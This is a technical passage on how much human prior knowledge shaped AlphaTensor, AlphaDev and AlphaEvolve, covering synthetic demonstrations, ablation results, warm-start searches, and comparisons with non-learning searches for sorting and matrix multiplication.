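For other problems, the designers changed the network. In arithmetic modulo 17, the numbers 1 and 16 are equally close to 0, which is not obvious from their size. To help the network learn this arithmetic, Fawzi and colleagues also gave it every multiple of each entry. The tensors in AlphaTensor-Quantum are symmetric, and Ruiz and colleagues added a step that exchanges information between rows and columns. Their network performed better than AlphaTensor's, and at size 30 it ran about four times as fast with a third of the memory.

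### AlphaDev's two encoders

AlphaDev's network encodes a program's instructions and their effects separately. Mankowitz and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to encode the instructions. The transformer receives each instruction as a code for the operation followed by codes for the locations it acts on. A simpler network encodes the contents of every register and memory location after the program has run on a set of inputs.

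With the second encoder, the agent does not have to infer what the code does. If the input is 9, 2, 7 and the program has just put the last two numbers in order, the network receives 9, 2 and 7 directly from the simulated processor. Two programs that reach the same state through different instructions also give this encoder the same input. The first encoder is still necessary because a program's length and speed depend on its instructions.

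This design contains less problem-specific knowledge than AlphaTensor's, because any program for a processor has instructions, registers and memory, whether it sorts numbers or not. Swapping moves in finished games would not work in AssemblyGame, because reordering two instructions often breaks a program. Mankowitz and colleagues list no ablation that removes either encoder, so the value of each is unknown.

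Mankowitz and colleagues built in more knowledge when they moved on to lists of six, seven and eight numbers. They replaced the transformer with a network that represents a program as a diagram. Registers, memory locations and the result of the last comparison are points, and instructions are arrows that show where data moves. This network suits branchless programs but would need substantial changes to handle branches.

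The team also proved that a program of the restricted kind it used for these lists sorts everything correctly if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. This reduced the number of test inputs for six numbers from 4,683 to 64, and for seven from 47,293 to 128. The theorem is a clear case of structural knowledge, since it makes candidates much faster to check without suggesting a program that would pass. (The team also used correct but inefficient programs as demonstrations for these sizes.)

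### Making five million solved problems

The program that Fawzi and colleagues wrote makes each synthetic demonstration in four steps:

1. Choose the number of pieces, with every number from 1 to 125 equally likely.
2. For each piece, fill the lists u, v and w with random numbers from F. In ordinary arithmetic, each number is 0 with a probability of 80 per cent, 1 or −1 with 9.9 per cent each, and 2 or −2 with 0.1 per cent each.
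3. If one of the lists is all zeros, draw that piece again, because it would add nothing.
4. Add up the pieces, and store the total as the problem and the pieces as its solution.

In arithmetic modulo 2, 0 and 1 are equally likely. The team generated five million demonstrations for each experiment.

Here is a small example with two pieces and lists of two numbers.

| | u | v | w | Nonzero cells |
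|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 at (1, 1, 1), 1 at (2, 1, 1) |
| Second piece | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 0) | −1 at (2, 1, 1), 1 at (2, 2, 1) |
| Total | | | | 1 at (1, 1, 1), 1 at (2, 2, 1) |

The two pieces cancel at (2, 1, 1), so the total is zero there. During training, the network receives the total and learns to propose the first piece and predict a return of −2. It then receives the remainder after that piece is subtracted, and learns to propose the second piece and predict −1. The obvious solution, removing the two ones separately, also takes two moves, but in the demonstration the first move makes a temporary change that the second cancels, as Strassen's products do.

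Most demonstrations look quite different from a matrix multiplication task. The tensor for 4×4 matrices has 64 nonzero cells out of 4,096, less than 2 per cent. A demonstration of the same size with the average number of pieces, 63, has roughly a third of its cells nonzero. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that random tensors have different properties from their targets, but report that training on both worked much better than training on either alone. This may be because every demonstration, like every successful game, ends with positions where only a few pieces are left.

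Synthetic demonstrations would be harder to use for AlphaDev. A random program correctly computes some function, but that function is almost never sorting. TensorGame can mix targets because the network receives the tensor to decompose as part of its input. In AssemblyGame, the target is part of the reward, and the network receives only the program and the state of the processor.

### How much of the training used demonstrations

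AlphaTensor trained on the synthetic demonstrations, its recent games and its best games. Fawzi and colleagues give the proportions in their supplement.

| Training steps | Self-play | Demonstrations | Best games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| After that | 70% | 25% | 5% |

Each step used 2,048 examples, so in the first 10,000 steps the network trained on about 18 million examples from demonstrations and two million from its own games. Those steps were less than 2 per cent of a full run of 600,000, but demonstrations still made up a quarter of the training data for the rest of the run.

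The collection of best games holds up to 1,000 of the agent's high-scoring games. The agent discovered these solutions itself, so using them adds no human knowledge of solutions.

### Removing one component at a time

Fawzi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic six times, leaving out a different component each time.

| Version | Multiplications in the best algorithm | Saving over the schoolbook rule |
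|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaTensor | 49 | 15 |
| No quantile value estimate | 52 | 12 |
| No retraining on best games | 52 | 12 |
| No signed permutations | 53 | 11 |
| No changes of basis | 58 | 6 |
| No self-play | 60 | 4 |
| No synthetic demonstrations | 64 | 0 |

Without demonstrations, the system saved no multiplications over the schoolbook rule, which takes 64. The version without self-play and the version without changes of basis did only slightly better. Both needed more than the 7 × 8 = 56 multiplications it takes to use Strassen's scheme on 2×2 blocks and the schoolbook rule within each block.

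The reward may help explain why the version without demonstrations stopped at exactly 64. An untrained agent almost never reduces the tensor to zero, so at first it learns mainly from the slice penalty, which favours removing one schoolbook product at a time. The penalty equals 64 at the start of the 4×4 game, since there are 16 slices of rank 4. Demonstrations give the network examples of completed games in which rank-one terms overlap and cancel, so it does not have to discover such games by chance. Fawzi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

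The version without self-play trained its network only on demonstrations, then used that network in a tree search for a decomposition of the 4×4 tensor. Its result of 60 shows that training on random tensors was not enough, even with search, and that the system also needed to train on the tensor it was trying to decompose.

The losses in the table cannot be added up as separate contributions. Removing the components one at a time adds 15, 11, 9, 4, 3 and 3 multiplications, a total of 45, although the full system saves only 15. Some components evidently depend on one another, and others may partly replace one another. Signed permutations, for instance, are changes of basis, so a version with neither might do much worse than 58. Some multiplications are also harder to save than others, since going from 50 to 49 is probably much harder than going from 64 to 60.

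The table gives one number for each version and does not show how much results vary between runs. A difference of three multiplications could be partly luck, though a difference of 15 probably is not. The table also does not show whether the weaker versions would have caught up with more training, or whether the components matter as much for 3×3 matrices, where the search is far smaller. It has no results for removing the specialised network, the standard form for moves or the swapping of moves in finished games, and none for a plain AlphaZero agent.

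Even the full system's 49 is one more than the current record in Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*.

### Learning from smaller sizes

The designers also chose which problems the agent trained on. In arithmetic modulo 2, an agent trained on every combination of matrix dimensions up to five found the 47-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices, while one trained only on 4×4 matrices found none with fewer than 49.

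To find out why, Fawzi and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch but put solutions that AlphaTensor had already found for two smaller formats among its demonstrations. The formats were 3×3 times 3×4 and 3×4 times 4×4. The new agent very quickly found algorithms with 47 multiplications again, but it did not when the demonstrations included solutions for only one of the two formats.

An algorithm for multiplying two 4×4 matrices can also multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×4 one if the 3×4 matrix is given a fourth row of zeros. Fawzi and colleagues did not give the agent this relationship between formats, but they did train it on the related formats in the same run. Without this shared training, AlphaTensor might not have set its best-known record.

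The experiment also shows how effective knowledge of solutions can be. The new agent was given the solutions to the smaller formats in advance, just as a human expert's solutions would have been. The agent in the original run had found them itself, so the same solutions can be a result of one experiment and a prior in another.

The team also trained one agent in both ordinary arithmetic and arithmetic modulo 2. This agent found a different set of algorithms, with the same numbers of multiplications as before.

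### Later attempts to reproduce the demonstrations

DeepMind had not released AlphaTensor's training code by November 2025, according to Zen and colleagues, so other researchers had to rebuild the system from its description. In *OpenTensor*, Sun and Li (2024) did this with a single graphics card. They trained mainly on synthetic demonstrations because they lacked the computing power to do much else, and found that more than 70 per cent of the demonstrations were redundant, meaning that a shorter decomposition existed.

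This can happen in the example with two pieces if the program draws a third piece with u = (1, 1), v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The third piece has the same u and v as the first, so the two merge into one with w = (1, 1). The demonstration then trains the network to predict three moves when two are enough. Sun and Li report that a network trained on such data always overestimates the rank. They filtered out redundant examples, apparently those in which pieces share two lists, though the condition is loosely worded. Their network then learned faster.

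The figure of 70 per cent may not apply to AlphaTensor. The only algorithm Sun and Li show is for 2×2 matrices, where each list has four numbers, and it uses eight multiplications, as many as the schoolbook rule. With lists this short, two random pieces drawn with AlphaTensor's probabilities share two lists, up to a change of sign, about 4 per cent of the time, and most demonstrations with ten pieces contain at least one such pair. For 4×4 matrices, where each list has 16 numbers, the chance for any two pieces is about three in a million, so even a demonstration with 125 pieces would contain such a pair only about 2 or 3 per cent of the time. Demonstrations for larger tensors can be redundant in less obvious ways, but no one has reported how often AlphaTensor's were.

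Zen and colleagues ran the closest thing to a second ablation, but on AlphaTensor-Quantum rather than AlphaTensor. With gadgets, an agent trained only on demonstrations matched DeepMind's published results on three small circuits, while one trained only by reinforcement learning did not. The gap was much smaller without gadgets. The demonstration agent again matched the published counts of 7, 13 and 13 T gates, the reinforcement learning agent reached 7, 14 and 14, and an agent trained both ways reached 8, 14 and 14.

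These results agree with AlphaTensor's ablation that demonstrations help, but not on whether they are enough. The circuits had five to eight qubits, so their tensors were at most 8×8×8, compared with 16×16×16 for 4×4 matrices. Random examples may cover small tensors well enough that the agent needs little practice on the target. Limited computing power and untuned settings could also have hurt reinforcement learning more than imitation. Combining the two still gave the best average on random circuits.

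### Examples that nobody played

In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) present AlphaTensor as an example of what AI can discover "through autonomous exploration". This leaves out the synthetic demonstrations, which were a large part of how AlphaTensor learned, since the version without them found nothing better than the schoolbook rule. It is an open question whether learning from these demonstrations still counts as tabula rasa learning.

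A synthetic demonstration is a game of TensorGame in reverse, which starts from the zero tensor and adds rank-one tensors instead of subtracting them. Producing one takes no knowledge of any matrix multiplication algorithm, so one could reasonably regard the demonstrations as another kind of practice that, like self-play, uses no human examples.

AlphaTensor's designers, not the agent, noticed that it is easy to build a tensor from known factors, and they wrote a program to generate demonstrations this way. The network started with random parameters but learned mostly by imitation in its first 10,000 steps. This order of training, with imitation before self-play, resembles that of the original AlphaGo. DeepMind uses "tabula rasa" to describe learning that starts from random play and uses no knowledge beyond the rules, and AlphaTensor's training fits neither condition well.

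The designers made 80 per cent of the entries in the random pieces zeros, which is close to the proportion in a known algorithm. In Strassen's algorithm for 2×2 matrices, 36 of the 84 coefficients are nonzero. Applying it twice gives the 49-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices, in which 432 of the 2,352 coefficients are nonzero, so about 82 per cent are zeros. The schoolbook rule for 4×4 matrices has 94 per cent zeros. If the designers chose 80 per cent to match Strassen's algorithm, the demonstrations contained a small amount of information about known solutions. Fawzi and colleagues do not explain the choice, and they could have made it after trying several values.

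The results modulo 2 suggest that the demonstrations did not need to match known algorithms closely. In that setting, only half of the numbers in the demonstrations were zeros, compared with 82 per cent when Strassen's algorithm is applied twice, yet AlphaTensor still found its 47-multiplication algorithm. The demonstrations seem to have helped mainly by giving the network structural knowledge of how tensors decompose. Their use is compatible with the claim that AlphaTensor started without knowing any matrix multiplication algorithms, but not with the stronger claim that it learned only from the rules and its own games.

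## Starting programs and known solutions

The random demonstrations gave AlphaTensor solved problems, but none of them was an algorithm for multiplying matrices. Starting a search from an algorithm that already works would help it more directly. AlphaTensor instead starts each game from the tensor for the multiplication task, and the main version of AlphaDev starts from an empty program.

Mankowitz and Michi write that AlphaDev worked "by starting from scratch rather than refining existing algorithms". It can seem to have improved an existing sorting routine, partly because its routines replaced older ones in libc++. Mankowitz and colleagues also explain the swap move as a change to a sorting network, with the standard code and AlphaDev's code side by side. But the team made that comparison after the search, using the network as a benchmark that the agent never received.

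AlphaTensor's starting point reveals more about a solution than AlphaDev's does. In the original coordinates, the tensor for 4×4 matrices has 64 ones, and removing them one at a time gives the schoolbook algorithm. A correct but inefficient solution can therefore be read directly from the starting tensor. This is knowledge of the task, since the tensor defines the problem. AlphaDev's empty program leaves its input unchanged, so it is correct only for lists that are already in order and gives no information about how to sort the others.

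### Searching by random edits

Mankowitz and colleagues built AlphaDev-S to see how a search without reinforcement learning would do on the same problems. It adapts an existing method called stochastic superoptimization. Instead of building a program one instruction at a time, it keeps a whole program, makes a random edit and checks whether the result is better. The team gave it five kinds of edit:

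- add an instruction
- swap two instructions
- change an instruction's operation, for example from a move to a compare
- change one of the locations an instruction acts on
- replace an instruction with a random one

AlphaDev-S tries to minimise the cost

c = correctness + α × performance,

where the correctness term measures errors, the performance term is the length of the program, and α sets the balance between them. The team tried three ways of measuring errors. The best was the square root of the number of items that end up in the wrong place, added up over all the test lists.

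Three numbers have 13 possible orderings, counting ties, which gives 39 items to place. The empty program leaves 20 of them in the wrong place, for an error term of √20, or about 4.47. Improving on this takes at least five of AlphaDev's instructions, which load two numbers, compare them, keep the smaller and write it to the first place. This reduces the misplaced items to 16 and the error term to 4. The first four instructions lengthen the program without improving its output.

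A search that evaluates each edit by its immediate effect will struggle to get past this point. According to the paper, AlphaDev-S accepts an edit with high probability if it lowers the cost function, and otherwise rejects it. Taken literally, this rule means that a search starting from an empty program would get stuck there. But Mankowitz and colleagues also list an annealing constant among the settings. Such a constant usually lets a search accept some edits that make the program worse, so the actual rule was probably less strict.

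In the final settings, the edit that adds an instruction has a weight of zero, even for searches that start from nothing, and no edit deletes one. The program may have had blank slots that the other edits could fill or empty, but the paper does not explain this.

The team tuned α separately for each task. They set it to 0.01 for searches that started from nothing on three, four or five numbers, so correctness mattered far more than length. For the search that started from a working program for five numbers, they set it to 5. If the performance term counts instructions, removing one could then offset 25 misplaced items, so the search could pass through slightly wrong programs on the way to a shorter correct one.

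### Cold starts and warm starts

Mankowitz and colleagues ran AlphaDev-S from a cold start, with an empty program, and from a warm start, with a correct program such as the code for the standard sorting network. Both versions had at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev.

| Task | AlphaDev-S, cold start | AlphaDev-S, warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting exactly three, four or five numbers | Did not find the shortest programs | Matched AlphaDev's 17, 28 and 42 instructions |
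| Sorting up to three, four or five numbers | Found no correct program | Found correct programs, but slower ones than AlphaDev's |

The paper's text reports only that AlphaDev-S missed the shortest programs for a fixed number of items when it started cold. According to the caption of the results table, it found no sorting function at all. Either way, AlphaDev did much better than AlphaDev-S when neither had a starting program, and this comparison supports the claim about learning "from scratch without previous knowledge".

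Warm starts matched AlphaDev on the fixed sorts with less computation, which shows how much a known solution can help. For four numbers, AlphaDev's best program is no shorter than the standard network's, so a search that started from that network could match AlphaDev without improving on it. For three numbers, the swap move amounts to leaving out one copy instruction, so the shortest program could be one edit away from a suitable starting program. Five numbers were a harder test because the standard program has four more instructions than AlphaDev's.

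When the programs had to handle lists of varying length, AlphaDev's routines for all three maximum lengths were faster than those from the warm starts, which began with a working program.

### Why AlphaDev needed fewer programs

AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs on any of these tasks, while AlphaDev-S explored up to 31 trillion, about 2.6 million times as many. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that AlphaDev explores better because random edits keep AlphaDev-S near its starting program. From a cold start, AlphaDev-S cannot get past incorrect programs, and from a warm start, it gets stuck at a program that no small edit improves. AlphaDev's value estimate takes later steps into account, so after enough games its network can learn that two loads and a compare are useful even though they do not yet improve the output.

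To support this, the team drew a two-dimensional map of the programs that each method tried for lists of up to five numbers, with similar programs close together. The programs from AlphaDev-S fill a dense disc around each starting point, while AlphaDev's are more spread out and extend from the incorrect programs to a region of correct ones.

The map is weak evidence for the explanation. It measures similarity partly by correctness and latency, so a correct, fast program can appear far from an incorrect one even if their code is similar. It also covers only one task. Mankowitz and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and report no experiment that varies only how widely a method explores.

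The number of programs checked is also a poor measure of computation. AlphaDev took up to two days to train. If AlphaDev-S checked its 31 trillion programs in the same time, it averaged about 180 million a second, against about 70 for AlphaDev. AlphaDev used far more computation per program because it chose instructions with a large neural network and a tree search. Its lower count shows that it searched much more selectively, but not that it needed less computing power.

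On lists of varying length, AlphaDev's reward was based on latency, but AlphaDev-S minimised program length because timing a program after every edit would have been too slow. The team timed AlphaDev-S's correct programs at the end. For lists of up to five numbers, shorter programs tended to be slower, so AlphaDev-S may have lost there partly because it minimised length. Giving AlphaDev-S its own latency predictor would have made the comparison fairer.

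Mankowitz and colleagues did not report giving AlphaDev a warm start from a known program on these tasks, so it is unknown whether one would have helped or hindered it. They suggest combining the two methods in future work.

### The exception for six to eight numbers

When the team moved on to lists of exactly six, seven and eight numbers, it used a variant called AlphaDev-M, which did get help from working programs. According to the supplement, AlphaDev-M used "sub-optimal, but correct demonstrations" to guide its search. It also replaced AlphaZero with MuZero, a later DeepMind algorithm that learns to predict the effects of its moves. Running the tree search on these predictions made the agent faster.

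AlphaDev-M saved three instructions for sorting six numbers, two for seven and one for eight. The smallest sorting networks for these sizes have 12, 16 and 19 comparators, so if instructions are counted the same way as for the smaller sorts, the human benchmarks would have 60, 78 and 92 instructions.

The paper does not identify the source of the demonstrations. They could have been code for standard sorting networks, programs the agent had found earlier, or programs generated by AlphaDev-S. The team's study of length and latency included correct AlphaDev-S programs for six and seven numbers. These probably came from warm starts, since cold starts had failed even on three numbers, and would therefore be edited versions of known programs. If the demonstrations were either these edited programs or standard networks, AlphaDev-M learned from human solutions.

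This matters for the copy move, one of the paper's two named discoveries. The move saves an instruction in a network for eight numbers, and AlphaDev-M is the only version the paper describes as sorting eight, so the move seems to come from an agent that had been shown correct sorting programs. The other discovery, the swap move, appears in the program for three numbers, which AlphaDev found without demonstrations.

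### Building larger algorithms from smaller ones

AlphaTensor played no games for matrices with a dimension above five. After the search, Fawzi and colleagues obtained their records for larger matrices by combining small algorithms, using their extended version of a method from other researchers.

To multiply a 5×8 matrix by an 8×10 matrix, for example, Fawzi and colleagues combine an algorithm AlphaTensor found for 3×4 times 4×5, which takes 47 multiplications, with a known one for 2×4 times 4×5, which takes 33. The combined algorithm takes 287 multiplications, down from the previous record of 291.

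Strassen's scheme accounts for the total. Cut the first matrix into four blocks, with three rows in the upper blocks, two in the lower ones and four columns in each. Cut the second into four 4×5 blocks. Then add a row of zeros to the lower blocks of the first matrix so that all its blocks have the same size. Strassen's scheme now requires seven block products, but three of them are smaller than the rest:

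- m₂ and m₄ use only the lower blocks of the first matrix, so their third row is zero.
- m₆ contributes only to c₄, a lower block of the answer, so nobody needs its third row.

The four full-size products take 47 multiplications each and the three smaller ones take 33 each, for a total of 4 × 47 + 3 × 33 = 287. The 47-multiplication algorithm was new, but Strassen's scheme and the 33-multiplication algorithm were already known. AlphaTensor had also rediscovered Strassen's scheme.

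For 9×9 matrices, the outer scheme was one of AlphaTensor's own, with 15 products. Six are 3×3 products that take 23 multiplications each, and nine are 6×3 by 3×3 products that take 40 each, for a total of 498. Using the 3×3 algorithm at both levels would take 23 × 23 = 529. For each format, the researchers' program tried all of AlphaTensor's schemes as the outer one, with every arrangement of the zeros, and kept the best result.

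These records are consistent with the claim that AlphaTensor's agent started without known algorithms, because the combining happened outside the game. But the agent did not produce them alone, and some also depended on algorithms that people had found.

### From assembly code to C++

Engineers also had to translate AlphaDev's programs into C++ for libc++ before people could use them widely. A compiler then selects its own instructions to implement the C++, so the code that runs on a user's computer need not match either AlphaDev's 42-instruction program for five numbers or the 43-instruction one that the engineers chose to translate.

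The translation also allowed the routines to run on other processors. AlphaDev worked with x86 instructions, which ARM processors cannot run, but the C++ version compiles for both. The supplement gives these reductions in running time for 32-bit whole numbers, compared with the old libc++ routines:

| Processor | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 262,144 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 55.2% | 63.9% | 70.9% | 1.0% |
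| ARMv8 | 51.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 1.7% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 60.2% | 69.9% | 69.7% | No clear change |

For four numbers, AlphaDev found no routine shorter than the human benchmark, yet the new routine took 57.5 to 69.9 per cent less time than the old one. Most of this gain must therefore come from the switch to branchless code. The gains for three and five numbers are similar in size, so most of those probably have the same cause.

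The new routines were not always faster. On the Intel processor, sorting 262,144 floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part) took 1.2 per cent longer than with the old ones.

### AlphaEvolve starts from a program

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, always starts from a program that the user supplies. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user marks the parts of the program that the system may change and provides a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

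1. It picks a program from a database of earlier versions, along with some other good ones as inspiration.
2. It puts them in a prompt and asks a language model for changes.
3. It runs the changed program, scores it and adds it to the database.

Like AlphaDev-S, the system edits complete programs, but a language model proposes the edits, whereas AlphaDev-S makes them at random. The first version used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Such models learn from large amounts of text and code that people wrote. Users can also put equations, code or research papers in the prompt. Novikov and colleagues report that better language models gave better results, but this doesn't show whether the improvement came from the models' knowledge or their reasoning.

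For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started with a program that searches for multiplication algorithms, and its task was to improve this search. The program begins each search by filling the lists u, v and w with random numbers rather than a known decomposition. It then adjusts the numbers repeatedly to bring the sum of the rank-one tensors closer to the target. For 4×4 matrices and 48 terms, there are 2,304 numbers to adjust.

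Google DeepMind (2025) calls the starting point a "minimal code skeleton". According to the white paper, the skeleton included a way of choosing the initial numbers, a measure of error, and Adam, a standard method for adjusting the numbers. This is structural knowledge, since someone could write such a program without knowing any fast way to multiply matrices. For some formats, the researchers improved the results further by adding their own ideas to the starting program. They did not need to for 4×4 matrices.

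The final search program was 15 edits away from the original. Among other changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, discouraged large numbers and added a penalty that pulled values towards whole numbers and halves. Most of these are familiar machine learning techniques, so the human knowledge visible in the edits is about searching rather than multiplying matrices. The models' training data probably also included material on Strassen's algorithm and AlphaTensor, but the edits don't show whether this helped.

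### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's search program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. Unlike Winograd's method, it also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply N×N matrices in a number of steps that grows roughly as N^2.79. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix formats in all.

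This algorithm's coefficients are complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are whole numbers or halves. AlphaTensor could not have found it, because its factor set had neither fractions nor i. But people also chose the kind of coefficients for AlphaEvolve. The published list of edits shows that the original program already used complex numbers. The evaluation rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole number or half before checking the result, and the prompt included a request for solutions close to such values.

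AlphaEvolve used a different set of coefficients, a different kind of search, and language models trained on human text. No experiment has separated the effects of these three differences, so it is hard to credit the improvement from 49 to 48 to any one of them.

Within weeks, Dumas and colleagues showed that complex numbers were unnecessary by giving a version with rational coefficients. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents a version that works in any number system that allows division by 2, using 204 operations besides the 48 multiplications. It gives operation counts but no running times. Division by 2 is impossible in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 equals 0, so AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for that arithmetic remains a separate record. Epoch AI lists finding a 47-multiplication scheme for complex numbers as an open problem.

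### Later work with AlphaEvolve

An open-source system of the same type followed within months. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) worked on the exponent for very large matrices. Earlier researchers had turned part of this question into an optimisation problem in which every valid solution proves an upper bound on the exponent. The best bound at the time was 2.371339. Dupont and colleagues first designed a new solver by hand, which could handle about seven million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for the earlier one, and then had AlphaEvolve edit it.

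The new solver alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097, and AlphaEvolve's edits brought the total improvement to 0.000162, for a bound of 2.371177. The human-designed solver therefore accounted for about 60 per cent of the gain. It started from random numbers, but in the AlphaEvolve stage each new version started from the best solution its predecessor had found, so this stage had a warm start in both the program and the solution. The bound was the best known for only about three months, until OpenAI's method gave an exponent of 9/4 in November 2026.

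In the same month, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) reported in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* that they had used teams of AI agents to improve existing quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. This search also began with human-designed algorithms.

People can contribute a lot even when the starting program is simple. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes the usual starting program as "a naive, non-optimized solution". But the experts spent many months refining their instructions, because they discovered some of the constraints on a valid solution only after seeing AlphaEvolve's early results.

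## What search without learning achieves on the same problems

AlphaDev-S, the only search without learning that DeepMind tried on sorting, kept up with AlphaDev only when it was given a working program to start from. Other researchers have since built stronger searches without learning, for both sorting and matrix multiplication. Their results help show whether AlphaDev and AlphaTensor succeeded because they learned to search well or because their designers had stated the problems so well that many methods would have worked.

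### A sorting search on a notebook computer

In March 2025, Ullrich and Hack of Saarland University presented a search that finds short sorting programs in seconds or minutes, compared with minutes or hours for AlphaDev. Like AlphaDev, it uses moves, compares and conditional moves, but it assumes the numbers are already in registers. Its programs therefore leave out the memory loads and writes, so AlphaDev's 17-instruction program for three numbers is equivalent to 11 instructions here, and its 28-instruction program for four numbers to 20.

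The search keeps track of what each unfinished program does to every possible input. Three different numbers can arrive in six orders, so the state is a table with six rows. Each row lists the contents of the three main registers and a spare one, along with the result of the last comparison. An instruction changes all the rows at once, and the program is correct when the main registers in every row contain 1, 2, 3. The method is a version of A*, a textbook algorithm that always extends the most promising candidate next. It repeats six steps:

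1. Choose an unfinished program.
2. Add an instruction to it.
3. Discard the result if it can no longer become a short, correct program.
4. Check whether it sorts every row.
5. Discard it if it looks unpromising.
6. Discard it if its table matches that of a program already found.

Steps 3 and 6 always keep at least one of the shortest programs. In step 3, the search rejects a program that has overwritten the only copy of a number or has too few instructions left to finish sorting. To check the second condition, Ullrich and Hack calculate in advance the fewest instructions needed to sort each row on its own. Sorting all the rows takes at least as many instructions as sorting the hardest one. Step 6 removes duplicates, such as two programs that both copy one number and compare two others, but in opposite orders.

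The search decides which program to extend by counting the different orders that remain in the main registers. An ordinary comparator on the last two of three numbers reduces six orders to three: 123, 213 and 312. A second comparator, on the first and last numbers, leaves two, and a third leaves only the sorted order.

Step 5 uses the same count to prune more aggressively. It discards a program if the number of orders left is more than k times the lowest number reached by any program one instruction shorter. With k = 1, if a four-instruction program has reached three orders, step 5 discards every five-instruction program with more than three. This can remove good programs, as the results for different values of k show.

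| k | Shortest programs kept, three numbers | Time, three numbers | Time, four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 0.10 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 1.5 | 838 | 0.22 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 2 | 5,602 (all of them) | 0.63 seconds | 763 seconds |

A second cut allows only instructions that begin a shortest solution for at least one row. Both cuts are human priors about program structure. They assume that a good sorting program removes disorder steadily, which is not guaranteed. The equivalent rule in TensorGame, with AlphaTensor's slice bound as the measure of disorder and k = 1, would discard the position after Strassen's first product, because that move raises the bound from 8 to 10.

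### How it compares with AlphaDev

With k = 1 and both cuts, the search was much faster than AlphaDev for all three sizes. This comparison uses the times DeepMind reported for its systems.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Hack's search | 0.10 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| AlphaDev-S, warm start | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 5.75 hours |

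AlphaDev also used far more hardware, including 16 TPU cores for training alone. But the gap in speed shrinks as the problem grows. AlphaDev was about 3,700 times slower for three numbers and about 95 times slower for five. For three numbers, it examined about 400,000 programs, compared with about 7,000 for Ullrich and Hack's search, but for five numbers each examined about six million. AlphaDev's network was therefore roughly as selective as the hand-written cuts at five numbers, even though nobody had given it a measure of disorder. It was still slower because evaluating each program took much more computation.

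The search can also prove that no shorter program exists, if the cuts are off. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 11 instructions is the minimum for three numbers within their instruction set, which supports the narrow version of DeepMind's claim about 17. For four numbers, they spent two weeks ruling out every program with 19 instructions. The minimum for programs of this type is therefore 20, the length of the standard sorting network, which is why AlphaDev saved no instructions on four numbers.

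Ullrich and Hack did not prove a minimum length for sorting five numbers, but they give the best length as about 33 instructions. Adding five loads and five writes makes 43, one more than AlphaDev's shortest program. AlphaDev may have saved an instruction by using memory partway through, which a search confined to registers cannot do. Ullrich and Hack considered the search impractical for six numbers because each state would have to track 720 orderings.

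The search found all 5,602 of the shortest programs for sorting three numbers, so they were all timed. On the study's own benchmark, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9, although all have the same number of instructions. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds.

Using different instructions gained more than this. Processors have instructions that directly compute the smaller or larger of two numbers, and a comparator built from them takes three instructions instead of four. Ullrich and Hack also ran their search with these instructions.

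| Numbers to sort | Best program found with conditional moves | Standard network with min and max | Best program found with min and max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.80 ms | 5.29 ms | 4.57 ms |
| 4 | 9.48 ms | 8.12 ms | 7.00 ms |
| 5 | 14.84 ms | 12.23 ms | 10.66 ms |

Even the standard network, implemented with the new instructions and no search, ran faster than the best program the search had found with the old ones. AlphaDev could not have found this speedup because the new instructions were not among its moves. At least on this benchmark, the designers' choice of moves affected speed more than the quality of the search did.

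### General-purpose solvers on the sorting problem

Tests of standard solvers on the sorting problem suggest that a good problem statement is not enough. Ullrich and Hack tried several families of solvers, including planners, integer programming and solvers that check logical conditions. The best logical solver took 25 minutes to find a program that sorts three numbers, the best planner took 3.5 seconds, and integer programming found none. Stoke, an existing program that searches by random edits, failed on three numbers even when it started from a correct program. None of the methods that found a program for three numbers found one for four, even with up to a week on a machine with a terabyte of memory.

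One of the few measurements of how pruning rules affect search time comes from a solver called Chuffed. With no extra rules, it took 232 seconds to find a program that sorts three numbers. Banning two compares in a row, which is also one of AlphaDev's six rules, cut this to 10 seconds. Adding a fixed order for the two registers in a comparison cut it to 0.87 seconds. But also banning reads from empty registers, another of AlphaDev's rules, raised it to 54 seconds. A rule that shrinks the search space can evidently still slow down a particular solver, and the same rules may have affected AlphaDev quite differently.

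### Flip graphs

For matrix multiplication, the most successful search without learning starts from a working algorithm, usually the schoolbook one. The schoolbook algorithm follows directly from the tensor, so the search doesn't require a known fast algorithm. Kauers and Moosbauer introduced this method in 2022, soon after AlphaTensor appeared.

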